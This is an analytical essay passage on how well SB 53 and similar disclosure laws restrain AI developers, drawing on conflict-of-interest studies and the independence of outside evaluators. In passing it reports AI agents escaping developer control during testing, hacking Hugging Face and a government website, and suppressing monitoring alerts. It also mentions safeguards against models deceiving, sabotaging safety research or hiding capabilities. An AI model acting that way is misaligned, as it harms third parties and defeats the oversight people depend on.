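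Employees can act earliest, because they may know the results before the release. A transparency report lets them compare what happened inside the company with what it has told everyone else. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against certain employees who report catastrophic risks, and it requires developers to set up an internal channel for such reports. Those employees can sue if a developer retaliates. The law gives nobody else a private right to sue, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). These protections don't remove an employee's financial interest in the company. If she holds $2 million of its shares and her report would lower their value by 5 per cent, she would lose $100,000 by making it.

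Researchers and journalists can read the reports closely and repeat some tests, and they have no contract with the developer to lose. But they can't compel anyone to act, so they depend on other recipients to do so. Rival developers could do some of the same work with greater expertise. In the food industry, US law allows competitors to sue over deceptive claims, and Shen and colleagues describe how POM Wonderful, a pomegranate juice company, sued Coca-Cola over its use of the fruit. The Federal Trade Commission was investigating POM's own health claims at about the same time. A developer might prefer not to challenge a rival's reports if its own have similar weaknesses.

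Members of the public who aren't customers can act on what they learn only through politics, and their representatives have shown some interest. In 2026 a bipartisan coalition of state attorneys general urged Congress to regulate large AI models, citing the recent cyber incidents and warnings from insiders, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

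### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the first to reach "high" risk for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework, the company's frontier AI framework. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported the dispute that followed.

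The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own commitments by releasing a model without the extra safeguards that its framework provides for at the "high" level. Those safeguards are intended to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. Because SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes, breaking a promise in the framework can also break the law.

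OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, though it conceded the wording was "ambiguous". It said the safeguards were required only for models that combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. It had explained this interpretation in the system card it published with GPT-5.3-Codex. The company believed the model lacked this autonomy, citing tests and the judgement of its internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. But it acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and was relying on indirect tests until it developed better ones.

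The Midas Project answered that OpenAI couldn't prove its claim, since an earlier, less capable OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It added that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguous rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the possible violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. A company can choose its own safety plan and change it when necessary, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it.

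The episode is partly a success for disclosure, because the Midas Project did about as well as an outside reader could. Within days, it found what looked like a contradiction by comparing two public documents, which required no access to the model.

But reading the framework could settle only what it meant, not whether the model had long-range autonomy. That was a question of judgement, and the company that wanted to release the model answered it using tests it admitted were imperfect. The company also interpreted its own unclear sentence in the way that allowed the release. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against whoever drafted it. If regulators did the same with frameworks, developers would gain less from vague wording.

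No public decision on the complaint has followed. The California Attorney General's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but wouldn't confirm or deny any investigation. Nine months later, it sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents during testing. The first page of the lawsuit cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53, and press accounts of the suit don't mention GPT-5.3-Codex. The office may have examined the allegation and found no violation, or it may never have pursued it. Other developers can't tell which, so they have learned little about how strictly the state will interpret their own frameworks.

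### What a violation costs

Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. In May 2026 Anthropic put its annual run rate, meaning its recent revenue scaled up to a full year, at $47 billion. A developer of that size would take in $1 million in revenue about every 11 minutes.

| Law | Maximum penalty | Time to earn it at $47 billion a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
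| California's unfair competition law | $2,500 per violation | Under 2 seconds |
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | About 11 minutes |
| The EU's AI Act | 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover | About 11 days |

The European maximum for the same company would be about $1.4 billion. For a small developer, the AI Act sets an alternative limit of €15 million.

How a court counts violations could matter more than the penalty for each. At $2,500 per violation, the penalty would be trivial if the court treated a misleading report as one violation, but $2.5 billion if it counted a separate violation for each of a million people the report misled. Developers and regulators don't yet know how courts will count violations in a case about AI safety.

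Suppose that finishing a safeguard would delay a release by a month and cost the developer $200 million in sales, and that the developer sees a 10 per cent chance of a penalty if it releases without the safeguard. A single $1 million penalty would then have an expected cost of $100,000. The penalty would have to exceed $2 billion for waiting to be cheaper. Even the European maximum would fall short, with an expected cost of about $140 million. These figures leave out damage to the developer's reputation and anything else a court might order, which could easily exceed the penalty.

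A developer's chance of being caught breaking a disclosure law depends on who checks for violations. Shen and colleagues recommend that such a law name one agency to enforce it, give that agency enough resources and scale the penalties to the violation. They find that AB 2013, California's law on training data, does none of these things. It would most likely be enforced through the state's unfair competition law, which carries penalties of $2,500. A private citizen who sued under that law would have to show that she lost money because the developer failed to disclose something, and she could not collect penalties.

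SB 53 does better, because the attorney general enforces it and the Office of Emergency Services receives the incident reports. In November 2025 the attorney general's office was also planning to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). Expert staff don't guarantee enforcement, however. The US Food and Drug Administration employs many scientists, but Shen and colleagues report that it secured only two court injunctions for misleading labels between 1998 and 2008.

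The European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models only since August 2026, so it is too early to judge how willing it is to do so. Its powers under the AI Act to demand documents from a developer and to evaluate a model itself may prove more useful, because they mean it doesn't have to accept the developer's account of a risk. A developer that expects officials to repeat its tests has a reason to report them accurately, whatever the size of the fine.

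### What California learned by investigating

California's suit against OpenAI shows that a regulator may still have much to find out after a developer publishes its own account. OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack in July 2026 and later published technical and independent reports on it. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and then served a subpoena. According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) cautions that this is the company's own count, not a count of confirmed cyberattacks.

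No customer could have worked out that number from a transparency report. Bonta's lawyers allege in the complaint that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages that described selected incidents only in general terms. They also allege that it refused to give details of every incident it knew about.

OpenAI disputes this. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) reports that Pusateri said the company had briefed the attorney general's office several times and had found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack. The state points to one in June, when an OpenAI agent hacked into an Australian government website for health statistics. No court has ruled on these claims.

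Besides penalties, the state has asked for court orders that would change how OpenAI works, and for the company to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. Ho told Myrow that the suit might produce a fuller account of what happened, because each side can make the other hand over evidence. Myrow added that a settlement before trial could prevent this. Fifteen other states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the attack, and the Federal Trade Commission is investigating the whole industry, though its investigations can take years.

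Public statements matter in such a case even if no customer acted on them. The state alleges that OpenAI misled people by saying it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, from the Florida Attorney General's Office, describes a comparable claim that the company concealed serious risks of ChatGPT while marketing it aggressively. A regulator can compare a published assurance with what happened later, and if the two don't match, the developer may be held liable. Regulators can therefore satisfy the fifth premise more strongly than customers can.

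Regulators have interests of their own. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites an August report that California had attracted $366 billion in venture capital linked to the industry in 2026, about half of it connected to Anthropic and OpenAI. According to budget projections, this money helped turn the state's deficit into a surplus. California sued OpenAI anyway. But a state that depends this heavily on two companies has a reason to hesitate before imposing measures that would slow them down, and its residents can't easily tell whether it has hesitated.

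### Reports as evidence for lawmakers

Defenders of SB 53 can accept nearly all of this and reply that its disclosures are meant for policymakers rather than customers. Ziosi and colleagues describe a dilemma for legislators. AI changes so fast that an early law may lock in the wrong rules, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. They think SB 53 eases this dilemma by producing evidence about risks, which can inform later policy.

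Such evidence can be valuable to legislators even if no customer reads it or switches models. Suppose they think there is a 30 per cent chance that a certain risk is serious, in which case it will cause $5 billion of harm. A rule would prevent the harm but cost $2 billion whether or not the risk is serious. Without evidence, the rule isn't worth passing, because the expected harm is only $1.5 billion. If legislators could learn from honest reports whether the risk was serious, they would pass the rule only when they needed it. The expected cost would fall from $1.5 billion to $0.6 billion, so the reports would be worth $0.9 billion.

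This is the best argument for transparency reports, but the conflict of interest can weaken it. Suppose developers recognize and report a serious risk only 40 per cent of the time, and otherwise call it low. Legislators who know this will still do nothing when they read "low", because the remaining chance of serious harm is about 20 per cent. The reports are then worth $360 million, compared with $900 million if developers are honest and the rule takes effect before any harm occurs. Delay reduces their value even more. If developers are honest but half of the harm occurs before the rule takes effect, the reports are worth $150 million.

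So far, officials have acted largely on evidence from incidents. After the summer's attacks, California's governor signed two bills intended to strengthen safeguards and an executive order to speed up oversight of AI, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. OpenAI says it didn't know it had lost control of its agents until Hugging Face, the victim, told it about the attack. A duty to disclose can't make a developer report what it doesn't yet know.

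Voluntary publications have also mattered. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta's complaint draws on OpenAI's report that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, and on a later paper in which its researchers found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Hardly any customer would have cancelled a contract over either finding. Bonta, a regulator, understood their importance and used them, as Ziosi and colleagues would hope, though against the company that had published them.

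SB 53 has influenced lawmakers in New York and Illinois, which have passed similar laws. Those laws extend the duty to disclose, but they are not evidence that what developers disclosed led to better rules. Ziosi and colleagues treat SB 53 as a first step and want California to strengthen its capacity to assess models. Whether states can go further depends partly on the federal government. Donald Trump signed an executive order in 2025 aimed at blocking state laws on AI safety, and California's Department of Justice says it has opposed three federal attempts to prevent state regulation. If such an attempt succeeded, California's officials could still collect evidence, but they would have to persuade Congress to act on it.

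## How disclosers change their behaviour

A duty to disclose can change what a developer does even if nobody reads its reports, because people often work differently when they know they must publish the result. Loewenstein and colleagues note that when health and safety disclosures have helped, they have usually done so by changing the discloser's behaviour rather than the recipient's. The sixth premise, that the discloser responds by reducing the conflict, could therefore hold even where some of the others fail, although disclosers can also respond by giving worse advice.

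### When a warning makes advisers bolder

In the experiments with coin jars and house prices, advisers gave more inflated figures when they had to disclose their interest. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest two explanations. One is strategic exaggeration, in which advisers inflate their advice to offset the discount they expect clients to apply. The other is moral licensing, in which disclosure weakens advisers' sense of professional duty. Once they have warned their clients, they may feel that clients should look after themselves.

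Strategic exaggeration is a little puzzling, as Loewenstein and colleagues admit, because a purely selfish adviser who could gain by exaggerating more would have done so before he had to disclose anything. It makes more sense if he limits how far he is willing to mislead the person he advises. Suppose he is willing to push her guess $3 too high. He adds $3 to his figure if he expects her to believe him completely, but $6 if he expects her to ignore half of whatever he adds.

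Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested the two explanations separately. Many of the advisers who changed their advice after disclosure made it more biased, but a smaller group made it less biased, because they expected clients to reject an obvious exaggeration. The evidence for moral licensing was stronger. Participants judged it less unethical to mislead someone with biased advice if the adviser had first disclosed his interest.

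A developer has no reason to exaggerate strategically in a transparency report if it expects readers to take its rating at face value, but moral licensing doesn't depend on readers. A company that publishes a frank account of a model's dangerous behaviour might feel that it has done its duty and release the model with weaker safeguards than it would otherwise have required. This is a conjecture, since the participants in these experiments were not AI developers.

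### When advisers can give up the conflict

The advisers in those experiments couldn't avoid their conflict of interest. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) tested advisers who could. Advisers knew how many dots in a grid of 900 were filled in. Their clients saw only nine of the dots, received the adviser's suggestion and earned $5 if their guess was within 10 of the correct number.

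In the first experiment, advisers could not decline the conflict of interest. They earned $5 if the client guessed too high and $10 if she guessed at least 100 too high. In the second, they could accept a conflict, which paid $10 if the client guessed at least 100 too high, or decline it and earn $5 if she was accurate. The third experiment added a group who could choose whether to disclose. If an adviser in this group chose not to, the experimenters told the client about that choice.

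| Experiment | Advisers who had the conflict | Average advice, in dots above the truth | Clients who guessed accurately | Clients' average earnings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1: no choice, conflict hidden | 100% | 29 | 27% | $1.37 |
| 1: no choice, conflict disclosed | 100% | 92 | 13% | $0.65 |
| 2: choice, no disclosure | 63% | 62 | 14% | $0.71 |
| 2: choice, mandatory disclosure | 33% | 8 | 35% | $1.73 |
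| 3: choice, no disclosure | 39% | 57 | 30% | $1.49 |
| 3: choice, mandatory disclosure | 16% | 23 | 51% | $2.53 |
| 3: choice, voluntary disclosure | 24% | 32 | 52% | $2.59 |

Disclosure made the advice worse when advisers could not avoid the conflict of interest and better when they could decline it. The advice improved in the second case because more clients had an adviser with no reason to mislead them, so the improvement did not depend on clients getting better at discounting biased advice.

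Moral licensing also seemed to disappear in the second experiment. Advisers who accepted the conflict and had to disclose it did not give significantly more biased advice than those who accepted it without disclosing it. Sah and Loewenstein suggest that people find it harder to excuse themselves when they have chosen the conflict. But only 17 advisers accepted the conflict knowing they would have to disclose it, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

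Most advisers who declined the conflict gave ethical reasons, and in the second experiment declining cost them money: they averaged $1.79, compared with $3.33 for those who accepted. A sacrifice of about $1.50 is weak evidence about what a company would do with hundreds of millions of dollars at stake. Sah and Loewenstein argue that larger temptations usually come with larger embarrassment, since a doctor who discloses a free holiday looks much worse than one who discloses a free pen, but embarrassment may not grow as fast as the money.

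Voluntary disclosure worked about as well as mandatory disclosure in the third experiment. Every adviser who declined the conflict chose to say so, and 11 of the 20 who accepted it chose to disclose it. But the experimenters made it obvious when an adviser had not disclosed. A transparency report has no line stating that the developer chose not to disclose whether its safety staff's bonuses depended on the release.

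### Advisers with a reputation to protect

Advisers might also behave better to keep their clients. Deck and Tracy tested this with 72 participants, half of them advisers. In each round, two advisers estimated the values of two jars of coins from pictures. Clients saw the advisers' average star ratings, chose an adviser, read that adviser's estimates and picked a jar. They then learned the value of their jar exactly and of the other jar to within $2, and rated the adviser. Advisers earned 75 cents for each client who chose them and another 50 cents if that client picked jar A.

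Clients were about 32 percentage points more likely to choose an adviser whose rating was one star higher than the other's. When clients didn't know that advisers gained 50 cents if they picked jar A, advisers showed no detectable bias towards it. When the experimenters disclosed the payment, advisers valued the same jar about 52 cents higher when it was jar A than when it was jar B. Clients did not give advisers significantly lower ratings for this. Given the same pair of estimates, they were more likely to pick jar A if they knew that the adviser would gain from it.

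The bias was small, about 3 per cent of a typical jar's value, and only 18 advisers had their interest disclosed. Deck and Tracy also point out two features that may have helped reputation work. Clients got a rough signal of whether the adviser had been right, and advisers earned more from attracting clients than from steering them.

Concern for its reputation is unlikely to keep a developer's risk ratings impartial, because readers get little feedback on whether the ratings are right and the developer probably earns far more from releasing a model than from being known for impartial risk assessment. Reputation should matter more for claims that customers can check, such as how well a model writes code.

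### When sellers choose how much to pay for influence

In all these experiments, the researchers set how much the adviser could gain from biased advice. In a real market, sellers set that amount, and they may pay less if they have to disclose the payment. *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks* (Inderst and Ottaviani, 2011) models this with two firms that sell through the same adviser.

Suppose the firms sell insurance policies. A policy is worth $2,000 to a client if it suits her and $1,000 if it doesn't. The low-cost insurer can supply its policy for $900 and the high-cost insurer for $1,300. Exactly one of the two policies suits her, and only the adviser can judge which. His estimate of the chance that the low-cost insurer's policy suits her is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent. She can buy only what he recommends.

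The adviser cares about commissions, but he also loses something if he sells an unsuitable policy. It might be a fine, future business or his peace of mind. If this loss is worth *w* to him and the insurers pay commissions of *f*<sub>L</sub> and *f*<sub>H</sub>, he recommends the low-cost policy whenever its chance of suiting the client is at least

½ − (*f*<sub>L</sub> − *f*<sub>H</sub>) / 2*w*.

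If both insurers pay the same commission, whether $10 or $1,000, he recommends whichever policy is more likely to suit her. Only the difference between the commissions sways him, and it sways him less the more he cares about suitability.

Some bias towards the low-cost policy is desirable because it saves $400. The ideal cut-off is 30 per cent, where the saving exactly makes up for the lower chance that the policy will suit the client. The adviser ignores the insurers' costs, so he will take the saving into account only if the low-cost insurer pays him more.

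If one of two insurers raises a hidden commission, the adviser recommends its policy on weaker evidence, but clients don't know this and pay the same price. If the commission is public, clients know the recommendation is less reliable, so the insurer has to cut its price. Disclosure therefore makes it more expensive to influence the adviser, and both insurers pay lower commissions.

Disclosure leads the low-cost insurer, whose policy the adviser already recommends more widely, to cut its commission more than the high-cost insurer does. With disclosure, an insurer setting its commission has to take into account the gap between what its policy is worth to the average buyer and what it is worth to the last client the commission brings in. If *w* is $300 and commissions are hidden, the average buyer of the low-cost policy expects it to be worth $1,679 to her, but the last client expects only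 $1,357, a gap of $321. For the high-cost policy the gap is $179.

| | Adviser cares a lot (*w* = $300), hidden | Same adviser, disclosed | Adviser cares little (*w* = $50), hidden | Same adviser, disclosed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low-cost insurer's commission | $393 | $132 | $615 | $359 |
| High-cost insurer's commission | $307 | $68 | $585 | $341 |
| Difference | $86 | $63 | $31 | $17 |
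| Chance of suiting the client at which he recommends the low-cost policy (ideal: 30%) | 36% | 39% | 19% | 33% |
| Average loss per client compared with the ideal | $3.27 | $8.98 | $11.60 | $0.68 |

An adviser who cares a lot about suitability recommends the low-cost policy too rarely even when commissions are hidden, because the $86 difference in commissions is too small to move him to the ideal cut-off. Disclosure shrinks that difference and moves him further away. An adviser who cares little about suitability recommends the low-cost policy too often, even when it has only a 19 per cent chance of suiting the client, and disclosure brings him close to the ideal. With these figures, disclosure does more harm than good if *w*, the weight the adviser puts on suitability, is above about $103. If the two insurers had the same costs, disclosure would lower their commissions without changing the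 advice.

The table combines the losses to the client, the adviser and the insurers. In the model, insurers charge the client everything she expects the policy to be worth, so on average she breaks even with or without disclosure. A regulator who mainly wanted to protect clients would therefore learn little from these totals. The harm from disclosure also depends on the more efficient seller paying the higher commission. If the seller with the worse product could afford to pay more, perhaps because its customers were less likely to notice the defects, a smaller difference in commissions would be better.

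These results don't apply directly to an AI developer assessing its own model, because it isn't choosing between two firms that pay it. But disclosure might make some payments within the company less attractive. If a developer had to reveal that its head of safety would earn a bonus for approving a release by June, readers would trust her rating less. The developer could then drop the bonus or keep it and accept the loss of trust.

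### What happened when drug companies disclosed their payments

Doctors can decline a drug company's money, so laws that make companies disclose their payments are a good test of whether people give up avoidable conflicts. Massachusetts introduced such a law in 2009. In *Regulating Conflicts of Interest in Medicine Through Public Disclosure*, Chao and Larkin (2022) compared its doctors with doctors in four other states over the two years before and after. The study covered 5,730 doctors and 262 drugs. After the law took effect, Massachusetts doctors prescribed significantly fewer branded drugs than the comparison group.

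Chao and Larkin's appendix, *Regulating Conflicts of Interest through Public Disclosure*, estimates that doctors wrote about 20 per cent fewer prescriptions for branded drugs than they otherwise would have, and 6.4 per cent fewer prescriptions overall. The estimated fall in branded prescriptions was still about 18 per cent when Chao and Larkin excluded drugs that a doctor rarely prescribed. But the effect was much smaller when they analysed the logarithm of prescriptions, which gives less weight to the heaviest prescribers. The direction of the change is therefore more certain than its size.

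Prescriptions began to fall before the state released any data, so patients and hospital managers can't have caused the drop by reacting to published payments. Chao and Larkin suggest that some doctors changed their behaviour to avoid looking biased. If so, the sixth premise held before anyone had tested the second, third or fourth.

However, Massachusetts also restricted what drug companies could give doctors. Some doctors may have changed their prescribing because they received fewer meals and gifts, not because they feared publicity. Comparing Massachusetts with other states can't separate the effect of disclosure from that of the restrictions if both rules took hold at about the same time.

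The law also seems to have worked less well on the doctors with the largest conflicts. UCLA Anderson Review's *Public Disclosure of Drug Company Gifts*, which summarizes the research using slightly different data, reports that the doctors who received the most money did not significantly change their prescribing. Chao and Larkin concluded that eliminating such conflicts might require an outright ban.

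Guo, Sriram and Manchanda (2020), in *Let the Sunshine In*, used insurance claims to study the same law. They compared doctors in counties on either side of the Massachusetts border, who probably had similar patients. Prescriptions fell in all three drug classes they examined: statins, antidepressants and antipsychotics.

*Doctors write fewer prescriptions after sunshine laws reveal drug company payments*, an earlier account of this research from the University of Michigan, reported that prescriptions for branded statins fell by 48 to 59 per cent, depending on the comparison group. But prescriptions for generic statins also fell, by 38 to 46 per cent, although the makers of generic drugs generally don't pay doctors. The researchers thought that doctors might have become too cautious about prescribing. Something unrelated to the law may instead have reduced all prescriptions in the data. If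 that explains the fall in generic statins, and it reduced branded ones by the same proportion, the law would account for a fall of only about 20 per cent in branded statins, using the midpoint of each range.

A national disclosure law followed in 2013. *The Effect of Information Disclosure on Industry Payments to Physicians* (Guo, Sriram and Manchanda, 2021) tracked $100 million that the makers of 16 diabetes drugs paid to 50,000 doctors over 29 months. Some states had introduced disclosure earlier than others, which let the researchers separate the effect of publishing the payments online from nationwide trends. On average, payments did not change significantly, but they may have risen for more expensive drugs and for doctors who prescribed more.

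The two sets of results needn't conflict. Companies and doctors knew about the national law once data collection started, so some may have changed their behaviour before the data appeared online. A study of what happened after publication would miss that response. But there is other evidence that disclosure affected small payments more than large ones. Deck and Tracy cite a 2019 study by Chen and colleagues, which found that in states with public disclosure, payments fell for doctors who had accepted less than $100 and rose for those who had accepted more.

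One explanation is that a doctor can give up a $40 lunch more easily than $40,000 in speaking fees. Companies may also have moved their money from doctors who had become embarrassed to those who hadn't. Total payments could then stay the same while becoming more concentrated, so counting the doctors who had given up payments would make the law look more successful than it was.

### Moving to products that the rule does not cover

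Disclosers can also keep the conflict by shifting to products that the disclosure rule doesn't cover. Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2017), in *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents*, found this in Indian life insurance. They sent trained auditors, posing as customers, to insurance agents and recorded what the agents recommended. In July 2010 the regulator began to require agents to disclose their commissions on one kind of policy, which combined insurance with an investment in the markets. Agents then recommended that kind less often and turned to other policies with high commissions that they did not have to disclose.

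A regulator that looked only at the policies its rule covered would have concluded that the rule worked. Inderst and Ottaviani describe a similar way around the rules in financial advice, where firms can reward advisers with research funding or training courses at expensive resorts, which a rule on commissions may not cover.

A developer that wanted to avoid publicity could similarly keep a risky model in-house for longer, since SB 53 doesn't require a public report at that stage. It could also offer a new capability as an update and decide that the change was too small to need a new report. Either choice might have a good commercial or safety reason, so avoidance would be hard to prove. A regulator would need to compare models the rule covers with models it doesn't, as Anagol and colleagues did with insurance policies.

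### Reporting duties that improved practice

In other markets, disclosure seems to have improved products. Sah and Loewenstein cite a US requirement to publish ratings of how easily cars roll over, after which manufacturers improved their designs. Carmakers, like AI developers, can't stop profiting from what they sell, but they could make safer cars, and the ratings gave them a reason to.

Medical schools also responded when the American Medical Student Association began to publish scorecards grading their policies for dealing with drug companies. Sah and Loewenstein report that many schools adopted stricter policies. In Washington, DC, where companies had to disclose what they spent on marketing drugs, spending fell between 2007 and 2010. This is weaker evidence, because spending might have fallen anyway during the recession.

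The car ratings and the scorecards both used a common scale, so a poor performer could see how it compared with others and what would raise its grade. Companies and schools did not grade themselves. A developer that rates its own model "low risk" on its own scale can get that rating by improving the model or, more easily, by judging it more generously.

Some evidence suggests that AI developers reveal more under pressure to disclose, as they did when researchers asked them to submit reports for the 2024 Transparency Index. It doesn't follow that they tested more carefully or built stronger safeguards. Researchers will also find it hard to repeat the Massachusetts studies, because SB 53 reached all the large developers at once. That leaves no similar group that the law doesn't cover, and there are only a handful of companies to compare.

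### Which conflicts a developer could give up

Sah and Loewenstein's results suggest that disclosure works best on interests that the discloser can do without. Developers have several of these, although they can't give up the largest one:

| Interest | How the developer could reduce it | What would remain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bonuses that depend on a release date | Pay the staff who assess risk the same whether or not the release goes ahead | Their shares may still rise |
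| Shares held by the people who approve a release | Have people with little or no equity make the decision | They still work for the company and may want it to succeed |
| A customer's contract or a funding round tied to a release | Agree in advance that a bad risk assessment can postpone it | Pressure from customers and investors |
| Revenue from selling the model | Nothing, unless it keeps the model off the market | The whole interest |

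None of the state laws requires a transparency report to disclose these interests. This omission matters little for the interest in the last row, which is already widely known. Requiring the developer to disclose it might even encourage moral licensing, because the developer couldn't remove the conflict.

The first three rows are more promising. If a report had to state whether anyone who approved the release stood to earn a bonus from it, a developer could change its bonuses so that it could truthfully answer no. The advisers in the experiment did something similar when they declined the conflict so that they could say they had none. Changing a bonus scheme for ten people would cost far less than delaying a model. But nobody has tested such a rule on AI developers, and the Indian study suggests that some would replace the bonus with a reward the rule didn't mention, such as a promotion.

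### Whether a duty to publish discourages testing

A developer can avoid disclosing an unwelcome fact by never discovering it. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a safeguard is weak, and that releasing the model with a weak safeguard would lead to incidents expected to cost the developer $300 million. A $1 million test would reveal the weakness, and fixing it would cost $200 million. If the results stay private, the test is worth running, because a one-in-ten chance of saving $100 million is worth $10 million on average.

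Now suppose the developer must also publish the original result, and a bad one would cost it another $150 million in lost customers. Finding the weakness would then cost $350 million, including the repair, while not knowing about it would cost $300 million. The developer is better off not running the test, although the public would be safer if it did.

This problem is smaller if readers notice that a test is missing and assume the worst, or if the developer can publish the result after the repair and get credit for it. It is larger if most of the harm from a weak safeguard would fall on other people, because the developer would expect to lose less and so have less reason to test. We don't know whether developers have skipped tests for this reason. Outsiders would find it very hard to detect, since a test that nobody ran produces no result that could leak.

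SB 53 partly guards against this, because a large developer can't quietly drop a test it has promised in its framework. But the developer can promise fewer tests in the framework, or word the promises more vaguely.

### Whether binding promises become weaker promises

A company that can break a promise without consequences has little reason to word it cautiously. Once the law makes the promise binding, a precise commitment such as "three weeks of testing" becomes riskier than a vague one such as "appropriate testing". The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex showed developers how closely a watchdog could read their wording. But customers have more reason to believe a binding promise, which helps careful developers, so the law could also lead some companies to promise more.

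Anthropic has published its main safety commitments in its Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023. The policy used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version also introduced public safety roadmaps and regular risk reports, so Anthropic committed to disclosing more while weakening its commitment to pause.

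Anthropic's stated reasons for the rewrite were mainly about competition, although it came less than two months after SB 53 took effect. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while less careful ones carried on, the world could end up less safe. That argument would apply with or without SB 53. It also serves Anthropic's financial interest in not pausing, so it should be examined closely, though not rejected for that reason.

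Competition seems to explain Anthropic's change better than fear of liability does. Anthropic had published a separate framework to comply with SB 53, so the law bound it more clearly to that framework than to its Responsible Scaling Policy. SB 53's penalties are also tiny compared with the cost of a pause. A company worried mainly about lawsuits would probably start by removing precise promises that it might break by accident, such as deadlines and numbers of tests, but Anthropic removed the promise that would have been the most expensive to keep.

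Liability could still have contributed to these changes. States can also sue under broader laws over misleading statements in voluntary policies, and a developer that feared such a lawsuit would have little reason to say so when it explained its changes. Comparing many developers' commitments before and after the law would provide better evidence, by showing whether they weakened the legally binding ones more than the rest.

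## When evaluators depend on the companies they evaluate

Unlike a reader of a transparency report, an outside evaluator can repeat a developer's tests, look for dangers that nobody tested for and judge whether "low risk" is a fair description. But if the developer chose the evaluator, pays it and decides what it may see, the evaluator's judgement may be conflicted too. SB 53 requires large developers to summarize the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved, but not to disclose the terms of their involvement.

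### What an evaluator can depend on

A developer can influence an evaluator in at least five ways, and the fee is only one of them.

| What the developer may control | How this can sway the evaluator |
| --- | --- |
| Selection | The developer can drop a harsh evaluator and look for a milder one |
| Payment | The evaluator may need the fee to keep its staff |
| Access | The developer can offer less time, a weaker version of the model, or nothing at all next time |
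| Publication | The developer can delay, edit or block bad news |
| Future jobs | The evaluator's staff may hope to work for the developer |

An evaluator that refuses all payment still depends on the developer for access to unreleased models. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, therefore define independence by what evaluators are free to do. Evaluators must be able to use their own judgement about methods and results, and to publish what they find, without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies their computing power and model access. They must also be able to repeat their tests and to keep working from one model to the next. Researchers who rely on a company's infrastructure may avoid findings that could lose them their access, even if nobody at the company has asked them to.

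Legislators usually forbid fees that depend on the evaluation's result, but evaluators still have a financial reason to avoid harsh reports. Suppose an evaluator makes a profit of $500,000 a year from one developer and expects to keep the contract for another five years, for a total of $2.5 million. If an honest but harsh report would raise the chance of losing the contract by 40 percentage points, it would cost the evaluator $1 million on average. The evaluator still complies with the rule, because this year's fee doesn't depend on what it writes.

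A developer can mislead readers by choosing which ratings to publish, even if every evaluator is honest. In the earlier example of risk ratings, an impartial assessor rated 20 per cent of dangerous models "low", and a model with that rating had a 2.3 per cent chance of being dangerous. Now suppose the developer privately asks three such assessors, whose mistakes are unrelated, and publishes a "low" rating if it gets one. A dangerous model will get at least one "low" about 49 per cent of the time, and the chance that a model with a published "low" is dangerous rises to 5.1 per cent. Disclosing the assessors' fees wouldn't reveal the problem. Readers would need to know about the ratings that the developer didn't publish.

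### Credit ratings after the issuers began to pay

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Investors used to pay for these ratings, but in 1970 Moody's began charging the companies and governments that issued the bonds, and Standard & Poor's did the same in 1974. This seems to have made the ratings more generous. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher on average. Once Standard & Poor's charged them too, its ratings rose and the gap closed.

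Before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that failed to get the top rating for a package of mortgages could also take it to another agency, as *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes. A US Senate subcommittee found in 2011 that more than 90 per cent of the top ratings given to subprime mortgage securities from 2006 and 2007 had since been downgraded to junk. The payment model wasn't the only cause, because the agencies had also badly underestimated how far house prices could fall.

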